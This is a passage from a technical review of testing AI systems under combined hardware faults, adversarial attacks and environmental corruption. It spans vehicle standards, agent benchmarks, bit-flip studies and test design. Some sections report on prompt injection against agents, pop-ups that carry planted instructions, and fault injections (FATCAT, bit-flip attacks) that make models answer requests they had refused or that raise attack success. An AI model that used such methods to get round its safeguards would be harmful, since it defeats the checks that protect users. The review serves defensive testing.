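Article 15 doesn't apply directly to most of the systems in this section. The Act excludes AI used only for military purposes, and this exclusion would cover SABER's vehicles. For cars, the Act leaves the details to the EU's separate vehicle-approval laws. The Commission must take requirements like those of Article 15 into account when it adds rules on AI to those laws.

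### Separate standards for road vehicles

Engineers who build cars work with a different standard for each source of danger.

| Standard | What it covers | Typical tests |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Malfunctions of electronic systems, including random hardware faults | Fault injection |
| ISO 21448 | Hazards without a malfunction, such as a camera that performs badly in glare, and foreseeable misuse | Difficult scenarios in simulation and on the road |
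| ISO/SAE 21434 | Cyberattacks | Attempted break-ins and malformed data |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Safety of AI components, including inadequate outputs and hardware errors | Tests of the model and of the vehicle |

ISO standards are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding. UN Regulation 155, which covers vehicle cybersecurity, is binding in the EU and has applied to all new cars there since July 2024. It requires manufacturers to show that they identify and manage the risk of cyberattacks throughout a vehicle's life.

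Some of these documents do address combinations. ISO 26262 covers pairs of hardware faults, such as a failed safety monitor followed by a failure in the part it was monitoring. Engineers must also rate each hazard by the driving situations in which it could cause harm, so they have to consider cases such as a brake failure on a wet motorway. The standard also requires safety and cybersecurity teams to exchange information. Under ISO 21448, engineers look for conditions that trigger poor performance, which can include combinations such as rain at night. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers both hardware errors and performance limits of AI.

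However, none of the four standards explicitly requires a test in which a hardware fault, an attack and bad weather occur during the same drive. A manufacturer can satisfy each standard with separate evidence for each threat.

This separation is defensible when threats are rare and independent. For the most critical functions, ISO 26262 sets a target of fewer than one dangerous random hardware failure per 100 million hours. If heavy fog is present 1% of the time, such a failure would coincide with it less than once in 10 billion hours, so testing the combination might seem a waste of money.

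However, one cause can produce both threats, and an attacker can wait for fog before acting. Manufacturers could test for such cases without a new standard. They already have a list of difficult conditions from their work on ISO 21448 and a set of injected faults from ISO 26262, so they could repeat the most important fault and attack tests in the worst of those conditions.

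## How far do these methods carry over to language models and AI agents?

A language model writes text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. An *agent* is a program that lets such a model act over many steps, for example by searching the web, editing files or moving a robot arm. Hardware, input and environmental threats all have counterparts in these systems.

| Domain | For an image classifier | For a language model or agent |
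|---|---|---|
| Input | Altered pixels | Misleading or malicious text and images |
| Environment | Fog, blur, sensor noise | Tool errors, changed interfaces, noisy documents |
| Hardware | A wrong weight or result while it processes one image | The same errors during long generations, often on many processors |

Text from the user, from tools and from web pages usually reaches the model by the same route, so input and environmental threats are harder to tell apart than with images. They can still be distinguished by cause. A page garbled by a poor scan is a corruption, while a page containing an instruction planted to redirect the agent is an attack, which researchers call *prompt injection*.

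Long tasks also give hardware more time to fail. Suppose each processor makes one unnoticed error per 10,000 hours, an illustrative rate. A five-hour task on eight processors uses 40 processor-hours, so it has a 0.4% chance of containing an error. The chance is negligible for a classifier that spends a hundredth of a second on an image.

### Open-ended answers, random runs and long tasks

Many answers or sequences of actions can be correct, so testers check the result of the task where they can. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2026), for example, checks whether the agent booked the cheapest flight for the right passenger, regardless of the steps it took. When no such check is possible, another language model often grades the answer, and its mistakes affect the score.

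The same agent can also succeed at a task on one run and fail on the next. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran 15 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, five times on each task. Wherever they could, they set the temperature, which controls deliberate randomness in the choice of tokens, to zero. Results still varied, which can happen because server load changes the order of calculations and therefore the rounding.

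The consistency score is the average of (2p − 1)² over all tasks, where p is the success rate on each task. An agent that always solves 80% of the tasks and never solves the rest scores 1, while one that solves every task 80% of the time scores 0.36, even though both have the same average success rate. With only five runs per task, the score tends to be too high. An agent with a 50% chance of success on every run would average 0.2 instead of 0.

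Rabanser and colleagues also made tools fail with a probability of 20%, changed the format of tool interfaces and reworded the instructions. Most models coped well with the tool failures and format changes, but some were sensitive to rewording. The study didn't include attacks, and it tested each change separately, so it doesn't show whether the changes interact.

Long tasks create a new way for threats to interact. Suppose a task has 20 steps, and an agent makes a mistake in 1% of steps and notices and repairs half of its mistakes. It completes 90.5% of tasks. A threat that doubles the mistakes lowers success to 81.8%, as does a threat that prevents all repairs. With both threats, success falls to 66.8%, below the additive prediction of 73.1% and the multiplicative prediction of 74.0%. The interaction comes from how mistakes and repairs combine over the task, as neither threat makes the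 other stronger at any single step.

### AgentHijack and ordinary computer trouble

Sun, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentHijack*, tested agents that operate a desktop computer by looking at screenshots and controlling the mouse and keyboard. They applied nine corruptions to the 369 tasks of OSWorld, an existing benchmark, for a total of 3,321 tasks:

- Five change what the agent sees: pop-ups, a different screen resolution, stray marks, subtitles and overlapping windows.
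- Two interfere while it works: an accidental click and a minimised window.
- Two are present from the start: a lost network connection and a login check.

The table shows the share of tasks each model completed, for five of the nine models. The last column is the mean over the nine corruptions, recalculated here because the published averages also include the clean score.

| Model | Clean | Pop-ups | Resolution | Login check | All nine |
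|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 24.2% | 10.3% | 11.7% | 10.5% | 18.1% |
| UI-TARS-72B-DPO | 22.4% | 15.5% | 14.3% | 9.4% | 16.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 11.0% | 1.9% | 6.4% | 6.6% | 7.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.1% | 5.2% | 7.0% | 7.8% | 5.6% |
| GPT-4o | 5.4% | 1.4% | 4.8% | 3.3% | 3.5% |

UI-TARS, a family of models trained to operate screens, did best, but its 1.5-7B version lost more than half of its successes when faced with pop-ups, a changed resolution or a login check. Stray marks, subtitles, accidental clicks and network errors each lowered that version's success rate by about two percentage points or less. With 369 tasks, a success rate of 24% has a margin of error of more than four points, so these small drops could be due to chance.

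A combined test of these agents would run into the floor problem described earlier. GPT-4o completed about 20 of the 369 tasks without corruptions and only about five with pop-ups. Several of these models are now generations old, and stronger agents' scores would have more room to fall in a combined test.

Short step limits may explain part of the losses. The paper gives the limit as 15 steps in one place and 10 in another. An agent that spends three steps closing a pop-up could run out of steps even if it understands the screen.

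Sun and colleagues also built an improved agent by adding further training and a second model that checks for problems. It raised the average over the nine corruptions from 18.1% to 22.3%, with the largest gains on pop-ups and login checks. Some of the gain may come from familiarity, because they trained the agent on 128 tasks from the same benchmark. When the starting conditions are faulty, the second model reports the problem and asks for a fresh start, which is sensible but removes the corruption instead of coping with it.

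### Is a pop-up a corruption or an attack?

Sun and colleagues define corruption robustness as average success on ordinary tasks in a disturbed environment. They define adversarial robustness by whether an agent carries out harmful requests, such as ones that violate privacy, in a normal environment. Neither definition clearly covers an adversary who disturbs an ordinary task.

Their sample pop-up tells the reader to click at a particular point on the screen, which makes it more like a planted instruction than a notification from a chat program. The drop from 24.2% to 10.3% may therefore be partly due to the agent following hostile text. To isolate this effect, a tester could compare the pop-up with one of the same size and position that contains a neutral message.

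AgentHijack's main tests apply one type of corruption at a time. Gupta combined reworded instructions with tool failures in a small study of 20 tasks, using Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o. Gemini's reported success rate fell from 96.88% with neither to 84.0% with both.

The starting figure of 96.88% is doubtful, though, because each combination had 80 runs per model, and 96.88% of 80 is 77.5 runs. The same percentage appears elsewhere in the paper as the result for all runs with the original wording, half of which had tool failures. There it equals 155 successes in 160 runs. The drop is therefore not a reliable basis for calculating an interaction.

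Gupta also compared two agent designs. The simpler one recovered from 38 of 47 tool failures and the other, which reflects on its mistakes, recovered from 35 of 52, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

### Natural corruptions and attacks on vision-language models

*Visual CoT Makes VLMs Smarter but More Fragile* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested two models that answer questions about images, LLaVA-1.5-7b and VisCoT-7b-224. It used eight natural corruptions, such as noise and blur, and four attacks, including FGSM and PGD, on four datasets. Each model answered either directly or after selecting and cropping the most relevant part of the image.

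The researchers applied each corruption and attack separately. The relative drop in accuracy (the loss divided by clean accuracy) averaged 26.3% with the cropping step and 18.6% without it. Models with the cropping step were still more accurate in 79 of 96 comparisons because their clean accuracy was higher. Cropping probably made the models more sensitive because a disturbed image can lead them to crop the wrong region, and that error then carries over to the answer.

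Relative drops in accuracy become erratic when accuracy on clean inputs is low. On scanned receipts, LLaVA without the cropping step answered 9% of questions correctly with clean images and 17% with distorted ones, a relative drop of −88.9%.

The study reports three of the four results needed for a two-by-two test of noise and PGD. On TextCaps, a set of photographs that contain text, VisCoT with cropping scored 68% on clean images, 51% with Gaussian noise and 20% under PGD. The predicted score with both noise and PGD is 15% if their effects multiply and 3% if they add. A tester could complete the design with one more run that combines the two, ideally using an attack computed through both the noise and the cropping step.

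M3-Test and TESTNAV, both described earlier, did run combined tests that included text, but neither covered hardware faults.

### One wrong bit in a language model

Huang, Di and Li (2026), in *Not All Errors Are Equal*, flipped one bit per run in three language models with 4 to 9 billion weights: Phi-3.5-mini, DeepSeek 7B and Gemma 7B. The flip hit either a stored weight or the result of a calculation. They used 13 tasks and repeated the injection ten times for each question. To remove randomness, they had the models always choose the most probable next token.

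The table shows average accuracy over the three models on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, and HumanEval, a set of programming problems.

| When the flip occurred | BoolQ, calculation | BoolQ, weight | HumanEval, calculation | HumanEval, weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No flip | 83.7% | 83.7% | 42.4% | 42.4% |
| While reading the prompt | 82.8% | 82.1% | 40.2% | 38.2% |
| At the first output token | 79.5% | 83.1% | 38.5% | 37.4% |
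| At a later token | 83.7% | 83.7% | 42.0% | 41.9% |

On BoolQ the first token contains the answer, so later errors cannot matter. A HumanEval program takes many tokens to write, and flipped weights did more damage there because a wrong weight affects every later token, while a wrong calculation directly affects only one step. The figures for later tokens probably understate the danger, because the researchers timed the flips at random within the maximum length, and some may have happened after the program was complete.

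Models can also absorb errors internally. On a set of science questions, a flip in any of Phi's first 29 layers left accuracy between 81.3% and 82.2%, but a flip in the last three lowered it to about 80%. Later layers seem to dilute an error, and few layers remain to do so when the error occurs near the output.

Which faults to inject depends on the hardware. *ReaLM* (2025) assumes error correction protects the memory, so it injects errors only into calculations. It measures severity by bit error rate, as the tests of image classifiers do.

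Averages can hide rare but severe failures in language models too. *Rotated Robustness* (2026) flipped random bits in OPT-125M, a small model, after compressing its weights to 8 bits each. At a rate of 3 flips per 10,000 bits, 26 of 500 fault maps (sets of bits to flip) made the model's text predictions collapse, while most did little. A test with only 30 maps would have a 20% chance of finding no collapses. In some of the collapses, one of the flipped bits alone was enough to cause severe damage.

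Numerical compression could also be a factor in a combined test. A tester would use the same design as for faults, running the full-precision and compressed versions of a model both with and without hostile text.

### Hardware faults and hostile text together

Rubey, Coalson and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?*, combined the hardware and input domains. They flipped two bits in one random weight and left the error in place for the whole task. They chose two flips because common error correction can repair only one. The study covered 6,814 runs of 218 tasks with Qwen3.6-27B, Qwen3.8-27B and Granite4.1-30B.

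Some agents recovered from their errors. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of tool use that includes prompt injections, the Qwen agents still completed about a quarter of the tasks in which they had made an invalid tool call, while Granite completed 3.3% of such tasks. No agent recovered after repeating one token until it reached its output limit. Over all three benchmarks, faults increased Qwen3.6's output by 38%, and runs with this kind of repetition accounted for 96% of the extra tokens.

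Faults barely changed the average success of prompt injections.

| Model | Attack success without a fault | With a random fault |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 32.7% | 32.5% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 2.6% | 3.0% |
| Granite4.1-30B | 51.3% | 49.7% |

Rubey and colleagues compared only pairs of runs in which the agent had received the planted instruction and completed the user's task correctly. This prevents a broken agent from looking secure merely because it can't do anything. But it may exclude runs in which the fault led the agent to abandon the user's task and follow the planted instruction, so the table could understate the danger.

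One fault had a much larger effect, raising attack success against Qwen3.6 from 31% to 43% over all the AgentDojo samples, and from 57% to 92% in a group of tasks on the messaging service Slack. The agent's success at its proper tasks hardly changed, rising from 56% to 58%, so an ordinary performance test would have missed the problem. The researchers picked this fault because it had already let one injection succeed, so the result is weak evidence of how common such faults are. They also call for more rigorous statistics to separate the effects of faults from ordinary variation between runs.

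In a separate benchmark of harmful decisions by agents, faults raised Qwen3.6's rate of harmful actions from 33.3% to 42.2% but slightly lowered the other two models' rates. These differences are weak evidence because the fault-free rates are all multiples of one-eighteenth, so they may come from as few as 18 runs per model.

*FATCAT* (2026) reports that deliberately induced faults in a physical chip made language models answer requests they would otherwise have refused. It also describes testing such faults on a model that controls a robot arm.

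### A small factorial test for an agent

Suppose a tester wants to know whether tool failures make an office agent more vulnerable to hostile text. The test has 50 tasks. In half of the conditions, the first call to the calendar returns an error, and in half, a document that the agent needs contains a planted instruction. The agent attempts every task ten times in each of the four conditions, for a total of 2,000 runs. These invented results show how often it completes the user's task:

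| | No hostile text | Hostile text |
|---|---|---|
| Tools work | 80% | 68% |
| Tool failure | 72% | 50% |

The additive prediction for the two threats combined is 60% and the multiplicative prediction is 61.2%, by the formulas given earlier. The measured value of 50% is lower than both.

The tester can estimate the uncertainty with the input-by-input comparison described earlier, using each task's four success rates in place of single right-or-wrong results. If all tasks are equally hard and the true interaction is the same for each, the result is −10 points with a margin of error of about 8. With one run per condition, the margin would be about 25 points, too wide to reliably detect an interaction of this size.

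As with images and fault maps, more runs of the same tasks can't replace more tasks. If the true interaction varies between tasks with a standard deviation of 20 points, the margin with ten runs grows to 9.7 points. Spending the same 2,000 runs on 500 tasks, with one run in each condition, would reduce the margin to 8.2 points, but the tester would learn less about how consistently the agent handles each task.

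The tester should also record how often the agent follows the planted instruction. This rate needs a different analysis because it is zero by definition when there is no hostile text. A tool failure can lower the rate by keeping the agent from reading the instruction, without making the agent any less likely to follow it once read. Suppose the agent follows the instruction in 20% of runs when the tools work and in 14% when the calendar fails, but the calendar failure also stops it from opening the document in 30% of runs. The agent then follows the instruction in 14 of every 70 runs in which it reads the document, which is again 20%.

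Making the same tool fail in every run keeps the conditions comparable. If the tester made the third tool call fail instead, that call might open the calendar in one run and send an email in another.

### Robots that follow instructions

Robot models that take camera images and written instructions as input face hardware, input and environmental threats together, because they also depend on physical sensors, motors and onboard chips. *STRONG-VLA* (2026) describes how small early errors in movement can add up until the task fails, so testers also judge these models by whether they complete tasks.

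*RobustVLA* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested such models with 17 perturbations of the camera image, the surroundings, the instruction and the robot's movements. The model π0 completed 96% of simulated tasks without perturbations. Random errors in its movements equal to 2.5% of the largest allowed value lowered this to 52.4%, and errors of 5% made it fail completely.

The researchers also ran a composite test, applying one random perturbation to the model's input and another to its output at the same time. Their specially trained version of π0 succeeded 14.5 percentage points more often than the original, so the training helps under combined perturbations. The test doesn't show whether the perturbations interact, because the researchers didn't compare the result for each pair with the results for the same two perturbations applied separately. The output perturbations imitate worn motors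 and outside disturbances. A computing fault could also corrupt a movement command, but the researchers did not inject faults into the chip or the weights.

*Bit-Flip Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) covers that missing part. Three chosen bit flips lowered a simulated robot's success rate from 88% to 0%, while 300 random flips did no harm. Attacks on models that generate movements by a different method needed roughly 100 to 300 chosen flips. OPT-125M did collapse in rare cases, so the random-flip result is reassuring only for the fault maps tested.

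Testers should check that the robot uses its instructions before adding misleading ones to a combined test. Fei and colleagues gave OpenVLA-OFT, the robot model from their camera and starting-pose tests, blank instructions, and its success on one group of tasks hardly changed. When they asked for a different object in the same scene, success fell almost to zero because the robot usually carried out the original task. They therefore left language out of their pairwise tests. A robot that ignores its instructions would show no interaction between misleading text and a hardware fault, even if the two might combine badly in one that follows them.

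## Why is a valid combined test suite hard to build?

A tester must choose a strength for every threat in a combined test, but a pixel budget, a fog level and a bit error rate have no common unit. A pixel budget of 8/255, fog at level 3 and one flipped bit in 1,000 are each reasonable settings on their own, but they are not necessarily equally severe. If the tester pairs a strong attack with weak faults, the result mostly measures the attack's effect.

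Even within the environmental domain, corruptions at the same severity level can differ in difficulty. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) finds weather corruptions uniformly harder than Gaussian or shot noise of a similar level. In *SwordBench* (2026), Gaussian noise visibly lowers the accuracy of CLIP, a model trained on images and captions, from level 3, while shot noise does so only from level 4.

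The largest change to any single pixel, the usual measure of an attack's size, isn't a common scale either. Turning one black pixel white gives the maximum value but barely affects the picture. In the 2025 study, this measure did not rise steadily with the severity of corruptions.

### Three ways to match strengths

One solution is to match threats by how much they lower a reference model's accuracy. Press, Schneider and colleagues (2023) did this in *RDumb* for pairs of ImageNet-C corruptions. Their benchmark fades one corruption out as another fades in, while keeping the difficulty constant. To find the settings, they divided the severity scale into steps of 0.25 and ran a ResNet-50 on 5,000 images for every pair of corruptions at every combination of levels. This took more than 463 million corrupted images. Matching 15 corruptions one at a time, at 20 levels each, would take only 1.5 million.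 *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) still uses the benchmark.

Matching the difficulty of different threats depends on the reference model. Hendrycks and Dietterich used AlexNet to adjust for difficulty, which Press and colleagues consider less relevant today. At Press and colleagues' medium difficulty, ResNet-50 scores 17.3% and a vision transformer scores 42.0%. The transformer's accuracy also stays stable as the corruptions change, so the match carries over to it reasonably well. A match for bit errors may not carry over between models, because a network's fault tolerance depends on its number format and the size of its weights.

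Testers could also match threat levels by how often they occur, for example by choosing the fog density and the bit error rate that a device meets in 1% of its operating hours. This method suits accidental threats, but the levels depend on the location and the hardware, and an attack has no natural frequency.

For deliberate threats, the tester can measure an attack by the effort it requires of the attacker. *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems* (2023) explains that engineers can rate this effort by the time, expertise, equipment, knowledge of the target and window of opportunity the attack needs. *The Space of Adversarial Strategies* (2022) adds computing time to the usual limit on distortion, with a weight for how much time matters.

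Rating the effort an attack requires involves judgement. *In-depth exploration on ISO/SAE 21434 and its correlations with existing standards* (Costantino, De Vincenzi and Matteucci) cites an analysis that found the vehicle cybersecurity standard's three rating methods neither equivalent nor interchangeable.

The choice of method can change which model looks better. In a hypothetical example, models P and Q both score 95% without threats. P loses 2 points per fog level and 5 per fault level, while Q loses 5 per fog level and 2 per fault level. Fog and fault losses add together.

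| Basis for matching | Fog level | Fault level | P | Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each threat alone costs a reference model 10 points | 3 | 3 | 74% | 74% |
| Each level occurs in 1% of operating hours | 4 | 1 | 82% | 73% |
| Each level takes an attacker a week to wait for or cause | 2 | 5 | 66% | 75% |

P is ahead whenever the fog level is higher than the fault level. Publishing the whole grid shows this, but a tester who publishes only one row has in effect chosen the winner. If a tester can run only one row, accuracy loss is a good basis for studying interactions because it keeps one threat's effect from hiding the other's. Frequency suits estimates of everyday performance, and attacker cost suits security tests.

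### Joint probabilities of rare events

The tester also needs to know how often a combination occurs to judge how much it matters. Multiplying the separate probabilities gives the wrong frequency when the threats share a cause, as in the overheating example. Suppose there is fog in 2% of driving hours and chip errors in 0.1%. Multiplication gives 0.002%, or 20 hours in every million with both, but if the errors occur only in fog, the correct number is 1,000 hours.

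With p and q as the separate probabilities, the joint probability can lie anywhere in this range:

max(0, p + q − 1) ≤ P(both) ≤ min(p, q)

Direct observation takes a long time. If a fleet records n independent hours without a single coincidence, the 95% upper limit on the joint probability is about 3/n. Showing that the joint probability is at most 0.002% therefore takes about 150,000 independent hours. Fog comes in spells, so the hours aren't independent and more are needed.

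A tester without such data can calculate the result at both ends of the range. If the system is acceptable even with 1,000 hours of coincidence per million, the exact figure doesn't matter. Otherwise, the operator can record visibility, temperature and corrected memory errors together on deployed devices. Corrected errors are far more common than harmful ones, so the operator can learn sooner from them whether faults cluster in bad weather.

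None of this applies to an attacker who can choose when to attack. Suppose there is fog 2% of the time, and an attack succeeds 60% of the time in fog and 5% of the time in clear air. An attack at a random time succeeds 6.1% of the time, but an attacker who waits for fog succeeds 60% of the time and has about 175 hours a year to choose from. The tester therefore shouldn't discount the result in fog just because fog is rare, but should count the waiting time as part of the effort the attack requires.

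### Can people still recognise the image?

Perturbations that are harmless separately can make an object unrecognizable when combined. *RobustBench* (2020), the paper behind the leaderboard mentioned earlier, notes that testers typically choose an attack budget so that no permitted change alters the true label. A budget that meets this condition for clean images may be too large for images that are already degraded.

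Suppose the letters on a sign are 60 brightness levels lighter than the background, and an adversary may change each pixel by up to 8 levels. On a clear image, the adversary can darken the letters and lighten the background, but a difference of at least 44 levels remains. Fog that lets through a fifth of the light reduces the original difference to 12 levels. An adversary who alters the foggy image can erase the letters completely by changing each pixel by 6 levels, so the classifier's error would not measure its robustness.

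The most direct check is to ask people. Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022), in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, showed images to about 2,000 people for 200 milliseconds each and asked whether each one contained a car. For each of eight image corruptions, the researchers estimated how much visual change people tolerate before their accuracy drops. They measured this change with an automatic image-quality metric, on a scale from 0 (no visible loss) to 1 (all visual information lost).

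On ImageNet photographs, people tolerated a change of 0.98 from defocus blur but only 0.48 from colour jitter, so no single cut-off suits both. A cut-off of 0.48 would exclude many blurred images that people recognise, but raising it to 0.98 would admit jittered images that they don't recognise. The limits also depend on the dataset. For JPEG compression, the limit was 0.94 on ImageNet and 0.60 on the much smaller CIFAR-10 images.

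Shen, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*, avoid a cut-off by comparing models with people over the whole scale. They collected answers from 7,718 participants on 14 corruptions. Their main index is

HMRI = 1 − (average human lead over the model) / (average human accuracy)

People's lead over the model counts as zero wherever the model does at least as well as they do. If people average 80% over the scale and their lead averages 12 points, the index is 1 − 12/80, or 0.85. The index therefore doesn't penalise a model for failing on images that people can't recognise either. No model in the study matched people over the whole range.

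People in both studies saw one corruption at a time, so the limits measured there can't be applied to combined corruptions. The quality measure works only for pixel-level changes, so it can't be used for rotation. People also saw each image for only 200 milliseconds, and with more time they might recognise images that were counted as unrecognisable.

### People against similarity measures

Altering an image can change its correct label even if the image remains recognisable. In *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, Riccio and Tonella (2022) had 220 people assess images from five programs that search for inputs a classifier gets wrong. For photographs of house numbers, on average only 38% of the valid images kept their original label. The figure was 9% for one generator, which produced convincing digits but usually not the intended ones. Most of the classifier's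 apparent errors on those images were therefore not real errors.

These programs don't combine weather and noise, so their rates may not apply to combined tests. But the result shows that a tester should ask people what they see in an image, not just whether it is valid. People can also disagree, as the two assessors of each house-number image did on roughly a quarter of the images or more.

Automatic checks take less human effort. Riccio and Tonella tried two validators that compress and reconstruct an image and reject it if the reconstruction is poor. The validators matched human judgements on 78% of images, but some errors were systematic. One generator turned house numbers into black-and-white outlines. People accepted 61% of them, while the validators, trained on colour photographs, accepted at most 1%. On ImageNet, the validators accepted every image from another generator. The two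 human assessors agreed on 10 of those images and judged that 4 of the 10 showed no real object.

Similarity scores have the same weakness. Arif and colleagues examined the images from TestifAI with KID, which measures how much a set of altered images differs from the originals. Two configurations with the same total severity scored 0.043 and 0.088, and only the first looked valid. On another task, recognisable and unrecognisable images could have equal scores. In their TESTNAV experiments, KID and a second measure also selected different sets of serious failures.

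Testers can use a similarity score to find doubtful configurations and then have people name the objects in about 100 images from each. If people are right 90% of the time, the margin of error is about six percentage points. Unless hardware faults corrupt the stored image, they don't change what people see, so one check covers every fault rate.

An even simpler option is to leave out the harshest level, as *SwordBench* does with level 5 because it alters images too drastically. This also removes some fair tests, since *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* found that people could still make out the relevant content of some highly corrupted images.

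### When a weak attack looks like robustness

Faults, noise and rounding can disrupt the gradients that an attack follows. The attack then fails to find a harmful change that exists, so the model looks robust. Researchers call this *gradient masking*.

Rounding creates flat steps. If a chip rounds 0.43 to 0.4, raising the value by 0.01 does not change the result, so the gradient is zero and PGD does not change the pixel, even though raising it by 0.03 would change the rounded value to 0.5.

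Random noise makes the direction of a gradient hard to measure. If the true gradient for a pixel is 1 and the noise has a standard deviation of 10, a single measurement has the right sign only 54% of the time. Averaging 400 measurements raises this to 98%.

Faults can saturate the loss. If a fault multiplies all of a network's final scores by 100, the same class still wins, but a 2-point lead becomes a 200-point lead. The usual loss function converts scores into probabilities, and at a 200-point lead the computer rounds the winner's probability to exactly 1. The gradient then becomes zero, even though the pixel change that fooled the network before the fault would still fool it. A fault can also produce infinite or undefined values, which make the gradient useless.

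In a combined test, gradient masking can reverse the measured sign of an interaction. Suppose the single-threat results predict 45% accuracy, and the strongest possible attack on the faulty network would reduce accuracy to 40%. If gradient masking weakens the tester's attack so that accuracy only falls to 55%, the tester will report that the faults protect the network by 10 points, when the true combined accuracy is 5 points lower than predicted.

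An evaluator should run these checks in every configuration where accuracy is higher than expected:

1. Raise the number of steps and restarts until accuracy stops falling.
2. Enlarge the pixel budget. Accuracy should fall to chance or below once the adversary can turn every image grey.
3. Try random changes and an attack that uses only the model's outputs. Neither should beat the gradient attack.
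4. Compute the attack on a fault-free, noise-free copy and apply it to the real configuration, as with the analog chip described earlier.
5. Average the gradient over many noise samples or, if the adversary doesn't know the faults, over many fault maps.
6. Treat rounding as if it were a smooth function when computing gradients, but keep it when scoring the result.
7. Use a loss based on the difference between class scores, and record how many gradients are zero or undefined.

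For each image, the tester should keep the worst result from all these attacks, but running them all takes a lot of computation. *RoBIC* (2021) rules out running 11 attacks on every image as too slow for a benchmark, and recommends fast attacks that come close to the worst case. A combined suite could run one fast attack on every configuration and the full set only where a second threat seems to protect the model.

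### What a random weight change leaves out

Attack libraries need a model that supplies gradients, while fault injectors work at levels from software down to the physical chip. Gnad and colleagues distinguish six kinds of hardware assessment.

| Method | What the tester does | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Formal analysis | Calculates the effect of errors on the algorithm | Ignores the particular chip |
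| Application level | Changes weights, inputs or intermediate results | Represents memory faults at most |
| Software instrumentation | Changes the results of running instructions | Depends on the assumed errors and covers few control circuits |
| Circuit or architecture model | Simulates or emulates faults inside the chip | Very slow, and needs the chip's design |
| Physical test | Exposes the real chip to radiation | Can hardly show which part failed |
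| Hybrid | Carries error patterns from a detailed level to a faster one | Takes considerable work to connect the levels |

Changing a random weight, the simplest way to simulate a hardware fault, produces the wrong pattern of errors for a faulty computing unit. Suppose a layer produces 64 channels of 56 × 56 values. One changed weight can alter up to 3,136 values, all in the same channel. A faulty unit that computes a 16 × 16 block of the result may alter 256 values, spread over 16 channels. If the fault is permanent, it also recurs in all other blocks the chip assigns to that unit, including those in other layers.

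The pattern of errors from a hardware fault depends on the chip as well as the network. Gnad and colleagues describe errors that affect single values, whole rows or columns, or blocks, and show that the rule for distributing work among the chip's units changes where the errors appear. Faults in control circuits can also freeze the program, which changing a weight normally doesn't do. A test that only changes weights can therefore overstate or understate fault tolerance, and the tester can't tell which from that test alone.

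The block-shaped errors that Esposito and colleagues injected are a compromise between speed and realism. Their patterns come from earlier fault-injection experiments, with separate settings for the share of blocks and the share of neurons affected. The method runs at nearly normal speed and keeps the shape of the errors, but it is only as realistic as those experiments, and the patterns may not fit a different processor.

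### Getting the tools to work together

An attack that takes the other threats into account has to pass gradients through all of them. Many corruption programs work on finished image files and don't provide gradients, so the tester has to rewrite or approximate the corruption. A fault injector that alters running instructions also corrupts the gradient calculation unless the tester restricts it to the model's forward pass.

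Speed is the other obstacle, because a 50-step attack on 10,000 images takes 500,000 passes through the model, plus gradient calculations. That is impractical on a detailed chip simulator or in a radiation beam. The tester can instead compute the attack on a fast software copy with realistic error patterns, then replay only the finished images on the slower platform, which takes at most 10,000 passes, or a few hundred for a sample. If the attack does much less damage there than on the software copy, the copy was probably a poor substitute.

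Several existing tools cover more than one type of threat:

| Tool | Threats | Do they act together? |
|---|---|---|
| RobustBench | Pixel attacks and image corruptions | No, it ranks models separately |
| TestifAI and TESTNAV | Several corruptions of images or text | Yes |
| ALLUDE | Painted attacks and simulated weather | Yes |
| DriveFI | Faults and traffic situations | Yes |
| Esposito and colleagues' classifier experiments | Faults and attacks | No, each example has one cause |

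No maintained package appears to cover the hardware, input and environmental domains together. Apart from RobustBench, the tools in the table come from individual research projects, so a tester may have to update them. Combining general-purpose libraries is more practical. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox provides attacks and PyTorchFI injects faults, and both accept models written in PyTorch, a common machine-learning library. The tester still has to write the connecting code and check that the changes made by each tool carry through to the others. A simple check is to set each threat to zero in turn and confirm that the results match the single-threat tests.

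### How an average can hide a catastrophe

Suppose a tester measures two models at every combination of four fog levels and four fault levels, each including zero, which gives 16 configurations. Model P scores 90% in 15 of them and 10% in the one that combines heavy fog with many faults. Model Q scores 84% in all 16. Heavy fog and many faults occur together in 0.002% of operating hours.

| Score | P | Q |
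|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 85% | 84% |
| Average weighted by frequency | 90% | 84% |
| Worst configuration | 10% | 84% |

P does better on both averages, although it is almost useless in one configuration. Such failures are even harder to see in the average of a larger suite. With 1,296 configurations, a drop from 90% to 10% in one of them lowers the plain average by only 0.06 percentage points.

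A plain average also depends on which conditions the tester includes. According to *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks* (2021), a model's average on ImageNet-C follows its robustness to blur more closely than its robustness to changes in brightness. Models developed with that benchmark as a guide improved much more on one group of its corruptions than on the rest. Weighting each condition by how often it occurs in use makes its influence on the average a deliberate choice. Shen and colleagues suggest, for example, giving heavy snow more weight for a system used in the Arctic.

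The worst-case score reveals P's failure, but it is little help in comparing defences if they all do no better than random guessing in the worst case, as in the benchmark by Dai and colleagues. *RobustBench* repeats two criticisms of an earlier benchmark, that it averaged over attacks instead of taking the worst and that it used excessively large perturbations. A tester has to avoid both mistakes, because averaging can hide failures and a worst-case score is no more useful if it includes unrecognisable images.

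Chance also lowers the worst measured score. If a model's true accuracy is 90% in all 1,296 configurations and the tester uses 1,000 separate images for each, the lowest measured accuracy will be around 87%. Rerunning the worst few configurations on new images removes most of this bias.

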